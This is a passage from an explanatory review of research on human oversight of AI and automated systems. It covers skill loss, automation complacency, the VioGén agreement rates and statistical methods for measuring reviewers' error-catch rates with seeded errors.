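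Mitchell and colleagues also use the theory of fast and slow thinking to explain why people give routine approvals so little thought. This support is graded "mixed" because attempts to make people think more slowly have had inconsistent results. The interviews with developers are more direct evidence of shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

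Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They rightly point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also cite a growing number of reports of mental decline and lapses of attention, but these come from a blog, a newsletter and an anonymous Reddit post, which can't show how common the problem is.

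### Skill loss and the colonoscopy study

People lose skills they don't practise. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that they lose more the longer they go without practice, and that general claim gets the grade "well replicated". But someone who uses AI at work usually still practises part of the job. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with much of the automation turned off. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. A reviewer needs similar mental skills to follow an agent's plan.

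The best-known evidence on AI comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

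| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced. If AI caused the drop, three months of partial use made them noticeably worse at working without it.

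However, the study did not compare these centres with others that never received the AI system, so other changes over those months could explain the drop. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The detection rate with AI was also below the original 28.4%, which fits either explanation, but that smaller difference could be due to chance.

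Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the system to point something out, rather than lost any skill. They could perhaps break that habit faster than they could relearn a skill. The claim that using AI erodes professional skill therefore gets the grade "mixed". The study also concerns doctors who used AI as an aid, so it doesn't show that approving an agent's actions has the same effect.

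### The brain activity of essay writers

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of essay writing as initial evidence that the mental toll of AI may be measurable. In it, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people over three sessions, with 18 writing with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 without help. Connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals from different parts of the brain are related, was weakest in the ChatGPT group.

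Lower brain connectivity during a task isn't evidence of damage. The people with ChatGPT had less writing to do, and it may simply reflect that, just as leg muscles are less active in a lift than on the stairs.

Testing for lasting effects requires taking the tool away. In a fourth session, former ChatGPT users wrote without help and showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided throughout. But only 18 of the original 54 participants returned, and they were split between people who stopped using ChatGPT and people who started. The unaided writers had also practised writing without help three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study.

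The researchers compared many pairs of electrodes and several types of brain wave, which makes chance findings more likely in such a small sample. A single study of this kind is not enough for a replication grade. Its relevance to oversight work is also untested, since no participant had to catch an agent's mistake. Removing the study from Mitchell and colleagues' paper would barely weaken the case for their remedies.

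### Recovery when automation fails

Bainbridge's irony also predicts that people with more automation will cope worse when it fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance after a failure. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. AI agents analyse information, select actions and carry them out.

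In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning objected that this evidence came largely from simplified laboratory tasks. They found no such trade-off when professional operators worked in realistic plant simulators. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulator study used a type of automation unsuitable for testing the prediction, didn't measure routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect the effect.

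The claim that more automation worsens recovery from failure gets the grade "mixed". The laboratory and plant results could both be right, because plant operators have years of training and work with colleagues and written procedures. Many users of AI agents have none of these, which makes them more like the laboratory participants.

How easily people can recover from an agent's mistake also depends on the action. A programmer can take their time restoring an earlier version of an edited file, even after losing track of what the agent was doing, but nobody can recall confidential data that an agent has posted publicly. Developers of agents can reduce the need for quick human reactions by making more actions reversible.

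### The proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies to be used together. Most are better supported than the claim that oversight itself causes decline.

| Group | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Mixed |
| Decision design | Users review a batch of related actions together | Untested as a way to catch more errors, but fewer interruptions should reduce overload |
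| Behavioural monitoring | Employers plant known errors in the agent's work | Good for measuring catch rates in airport screening, untested with agents |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI | Practice maintains skills, but the benefit for oversight is untested |
| Workload and scheduling | Users take breaks and rotate between tasks | Well replicated for breaks in laboratories, mixed in the field |
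| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approval | Sound on ordinary incentives, without any theory of mental decline |

Some remedies could undermine each other. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users at high-stakes moments what evidence would change their minds. If an agent asks this 50 times a day, the question becomes one more prompt to click through. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

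Some experimental evidence suggests that regularly working without AI may help people catch its errors, apart from any effect on their skill. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people who temporarily did an automated task by hand detected more of the automation's failures afterwards. A software team could test this by having developers write some of their code themselves and checking whether they then catch more of the agent's errors.

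An automated check can also make the remaining prompts more worth reading. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that blocks 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the safe ones would block about 489, including 89 dangerous ones. If the software prompted the user about only these, 18% of the prompts would concern a real danger, compared with 0.1% if it prompted the user about every action. However, the 11 dangerous actions that the classifier missed would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

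## Measuring whether an oversight arrangement works

Many remedies for weak oversight, including practice cases, pledges and batched approvals for AI agents, are untested in oversight work. An organisation that wants to use them can test them by giving its own reviewers outputs it already knows to be right or wrong and counting the errors they catch, instead of guessing from experiments on students or airport screeners.

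### Green's burden of proof

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that government agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to test how well people and an algorithm work together before using the algorithm.

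Green also concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. That goes somewhat too far, since the child-abuse hotline staff he mentions did override many wrong scores. But his proposal doesn't depend on that conclusion. Even if the evidence is only mixed, an agency doesn't know whether its own reviewers will catch errors, and it can find out more easily than the people its decisions affect.

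Under his proposal, an agency first has to justify using the algorithm. Developers then test it with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggest that it improves people's decisions and that people can oversee it. The agency also needs a plan to keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, because judges, for example, have changed how they use risk scores over time. Finally, the public or an elected body has to approve the agency's report.

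A weakness of the first round of tests is that crowdworkers have little at stake. If they miss most of the errors, the agency has learned at little expense that something may be wrong, but it still has to test its caseworkers if the crowdworkers do well.

Green adds that good test results could make an unjust system harder to oppose. A high catch rate doesn't show whether the police should use face recognition at all.

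### Deciding what counts as success

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS, a score estimating the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentences if it never changes any. Under that standard, nobody could test whether judges were using the score well.

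*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by 20 researchers, offers a clearer goal. Oversight is effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. The framework describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this, and each calls for a different test:

- In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails. An organisation can simulate failures and time the response.
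- In error detection, a person spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. The organisation needs to count hits and false alarms.
- In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The organisation has to measure all three.

The framework leaves open the question of how to evaluate oversight. For error detection, Langer and colleagues' signal detection approach fills much of the gap because it measures sensitivity to errors separately from the tendency to object, so an organisation can see which of the two it needs to change.

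A test should also match the reviewer's role. The framework makes people who monitor many decisions in aggregate responsible for detecting patterns such as discrimination, so the organisation should test whether those people can detect them.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Many organisations already record how often reviewers agree with the system. A well-known example is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. The EDPS writes that an external audit found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, which it says raises questions about how independent their judgement is.

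Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* both take that figure from a 2014 study. The police have changed the questionnaire and the formula since then. The figure may still be about right, because officials also gave a rate of about 95% in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

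Even if the figure is correct, it is weak evidence of how well officers check the scores. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases. The table shows three reviewers who each check 1,000 of its outputs and reject 50. The second reviewer has the same sensitivity as reviewer C from the first section, but a stricter criterion.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the AI | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms |
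|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95% | 50 | 0 |
| Sensitivity of 2 | 95% | 26 | 24 |
| Rejects 5% at random | 95% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |

Green reports that European and British data protection bodies nevertheless treat very frequent agreement, in their guidance, as a sign that a decision is really automated. If an agency therefore required reviewers to reject at least 5% of outputs, the random reviewer would comply as easily as the perfect one.

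An agreement rate is useful when the system's error rate is known, because the two rates together put an upper limit on the share of errors the reviewer caught. For example, a reviewer who rejects 5% of outputs from a system that is wrong 20% of the time has caught at most a quarter of its errors.

Nobody knows VioGén's error rate in this sense, and its rules make agreement even harder to interpret. Officers can raise a score but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a score is too high counts as agreeing with it. Officers also fill in the questionnaire that produces the score, so one who believes a woman is in danger could mark more risk factors as present without this counting as an override.

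Later events don't settle whether a risk rating was correct. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, 8% of women whom the system rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The 14% figure doesn't necessarily mean the "low" ratings were wrong, since a low rating doesn't rule out further harm.

The homicide figures are similarly hard to interpret. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received one of the two lowest ratings, but those ratings covered 87% of active cases in 2021. Women with higher ratings therefore seem to have been killed at a higher rate, which suggests that the ratings contain some information. None of these figures shows whether the officers' reviews made the ratings better or worse.

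### Seeded errors

An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by putting known errors into their normal work, as airports do with threat image projection. Suppose a benefits agency inserts 20 wrongful refusals and a reviewer catches 14. The best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be higher or lower because chance affects the result.

A simple way to calculate the uncertainty when a reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors is to add two hits and two misses, which makes 16 of 24, or 66.7%. The standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 24), or about 9.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 48% to 86%, so the reviewer might miss half of the errors or only one in seven. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, which is the same rate in a larger sample, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%.

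Comparing two arrangements takes more cases. If a new screen layout raises the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the agency needs about 290 seeded errors under each layout to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Pooling results from many reviewers makes that number practical, though the average can hide a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

The agency also has to count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. It could, for instance, have an expert recheck a sample of rejected outputs.

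Inserting errors too often can make reviewers look better than they are. Because of the low-prevalence effect, people object more readily when errors are common. In the earlier example of an improved AI, the same reviewer caught 84% of errors when one output in ten was wrong and 42% when only one in a hundred was. If the agency seeded enough errors to make one output in ten wrong, it might report a catch rate of 84% when the ordinary rate was 42%.

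It is better to insert errors rarely and test for longer. If a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day and the agency replaces 1% of them with seeded errors, collecting 100 results takes 50 working days. Ten reviewers would produce 100 results in a week, but only ten each.

An agency can also recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers approved. This finds real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to insert, but it takes many cases. In the same example, the reviewer approved about 9,800 outputs from the improved AI, of which 58 were wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about three of those errors. EDPS warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and misses errors in cases outside the sample. It suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The agency must then weight the results, because the sample no longer represents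 all cases.

### What a clean record shows

An organisation also has to be careful when reviewers find no errors. For example, a state might let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions after they are made, and from then on they check only a weekly sample.

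Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 3%, or almost 300 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. If they find no errors in 500 patients, the highest compatible rate falls to about 0.6%.

These limits assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 70%, a clean record for the first 100 patients would be consistent with a true error rate as high as about 4%. The state could measure the share they notice by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to their queue and withdrawing them before any patient received one.

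The weekly checks could also miss a new problem for some time. If each sample contained 50 prescriptions and a software update caused errors in 1% of cases, the first sample would have a 61% chance of containing no errors. A mistake would do limited harm if the system could choose only from a short list of mild creams, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug with a narrow margin between a helpful and a dangerous dose.

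### When reviewers make the results worse

A high catch rate doesn't guarantee better decisions. Reviewer A from the first section checked 1,000 outputs, 100 of which were wrong. A caught 69 of the errors but raised 278 false alarms. If every objection reversed a yes-or-no decision, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 309. Reviewer C, who is better at recognising errors, would still leave 159 wrong decisions.

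C could improve the results by objecting less often. If C objected only when the evidence was at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, C would catch 46 errors and raise 16 false alarms. That would leave 70 wrong decisions, fewer than the AI makes alone.

Research suggests that such losses are common. In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (by 0.64 on a scale very similar to d) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23).

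People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, more organisations will probably be using AI that does better than their people.

These averages don't make a general case against oversight, because they cover very different tasks and most of the experiments treated people as partners who produce an answer with the AI rather than as a safeguard against its worst mistakes. A reviewer who makes ten harmless errors but prevents a wrongful arrest lowers average accuracy and may still be well worth having. An organisation should therefore decide before the test how harmful each kind of error is, then weigh errors by that harm when comparing the AI with and without its reviewers.

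### How solid is human-factors research?

Local tests matter partly because published research on people and automation has some of the same weaknesses as the studies that failed in the replication crisis. The spacecraft experiment on failure training analysed 23 engineering students, and the one on shared monitoring of a chemical plant had 36 participants. Statistically significant results from experiments that small often exaggerate the effect, as with the early priming studies.

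Few researchers have repeated these experiments under plans fixed in advance, and the field doesn't appear to have had a project like the Open Science Collaboration's 100 replications. Results from laboratory tasks may also differ from those in real workplaces, which is an issue in the dispute over whether more automation makes people worse at recovering when it fails.

Still, some of the effects are large enough to show up in small studies. The students in Skitka's experiment missed far more events when an automated aid failed to alert them than when they had no aid, and other teams have found similar problems in quite different tasks. The research on remedies is weaker because it often consists of one or two small experiments. An organisation can reasonably assume that its reviewers will sometimes follow wrong advice, but it should test any training course meant to prevent this.

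### Cost, gaming and missing answers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with checklists. An auditor can quickly tick an item such as "the reviewer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much", but the tick doesn't show whether the reviewer catches more errors. Tests can, but they need time and expertise, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. An organisation may also have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

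The effort required depends on what the organisation tests. At four minutes per case, 100 seeded errors take less than seven hours of reviewers' time in total. Preparing realistic cases will probably take more work, but an organisation can reuse errors it has already found. Small firms could share a collection of test cases, as long as reviewers don't see it in advance.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by testing when a checklist gives no clear answer. Requiring a test from the start would be safer for systems that can do serious harm, because a checklist can establish that a stop button exists but not that someone will press it in time.

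An agency that wants a good result could also game the test by inserting obvious errors or telling staff when to expect them. An outside auditor should therefore choose the cases and the timing, and report false alarms along with catches. Independent evaluation has been hard to get in Spain. Eticas says it offered the Interior Ministry a free, confidential audit of VioGén with access to the system, but that the audit never took place. It also says most studies of VioGén came from researchers who had helped develop it.

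The hardest objection is that many decisions have no known right answer. A high VioGén score brings police protection, which may prevent the predicted attack, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Researchers can't leave a comparison group of women unprotected to check whether the warnings were correct. People also disagree about what fairness requires. Langer and colleagues write in their signal detection paper that anyone measuring how well reviewers detect unfair outputs first has to choose a standard of fairness.

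Even in such work, some errors are clear. A risk score may be based on another person's criminal record, or a refusal may be made without considering a document in the file. An organisation can seed errors like these without settling on the ideal decision, as long as it doesn't present the result as the catch rate for every kind of error.

An organisation can also test for consistency by giving two groups of reviewers the same application and AI recommendation, changing only the applicant's name, and comparing how often each group overrides the recommendation. For cases that need judgement, several experts could decide independently before anyone sees the AI's answer. If the experts agree on 80 of 100 cases, the organisation can score its reviewers on those 80 and use the other 20 to find where it needs clearer rules.
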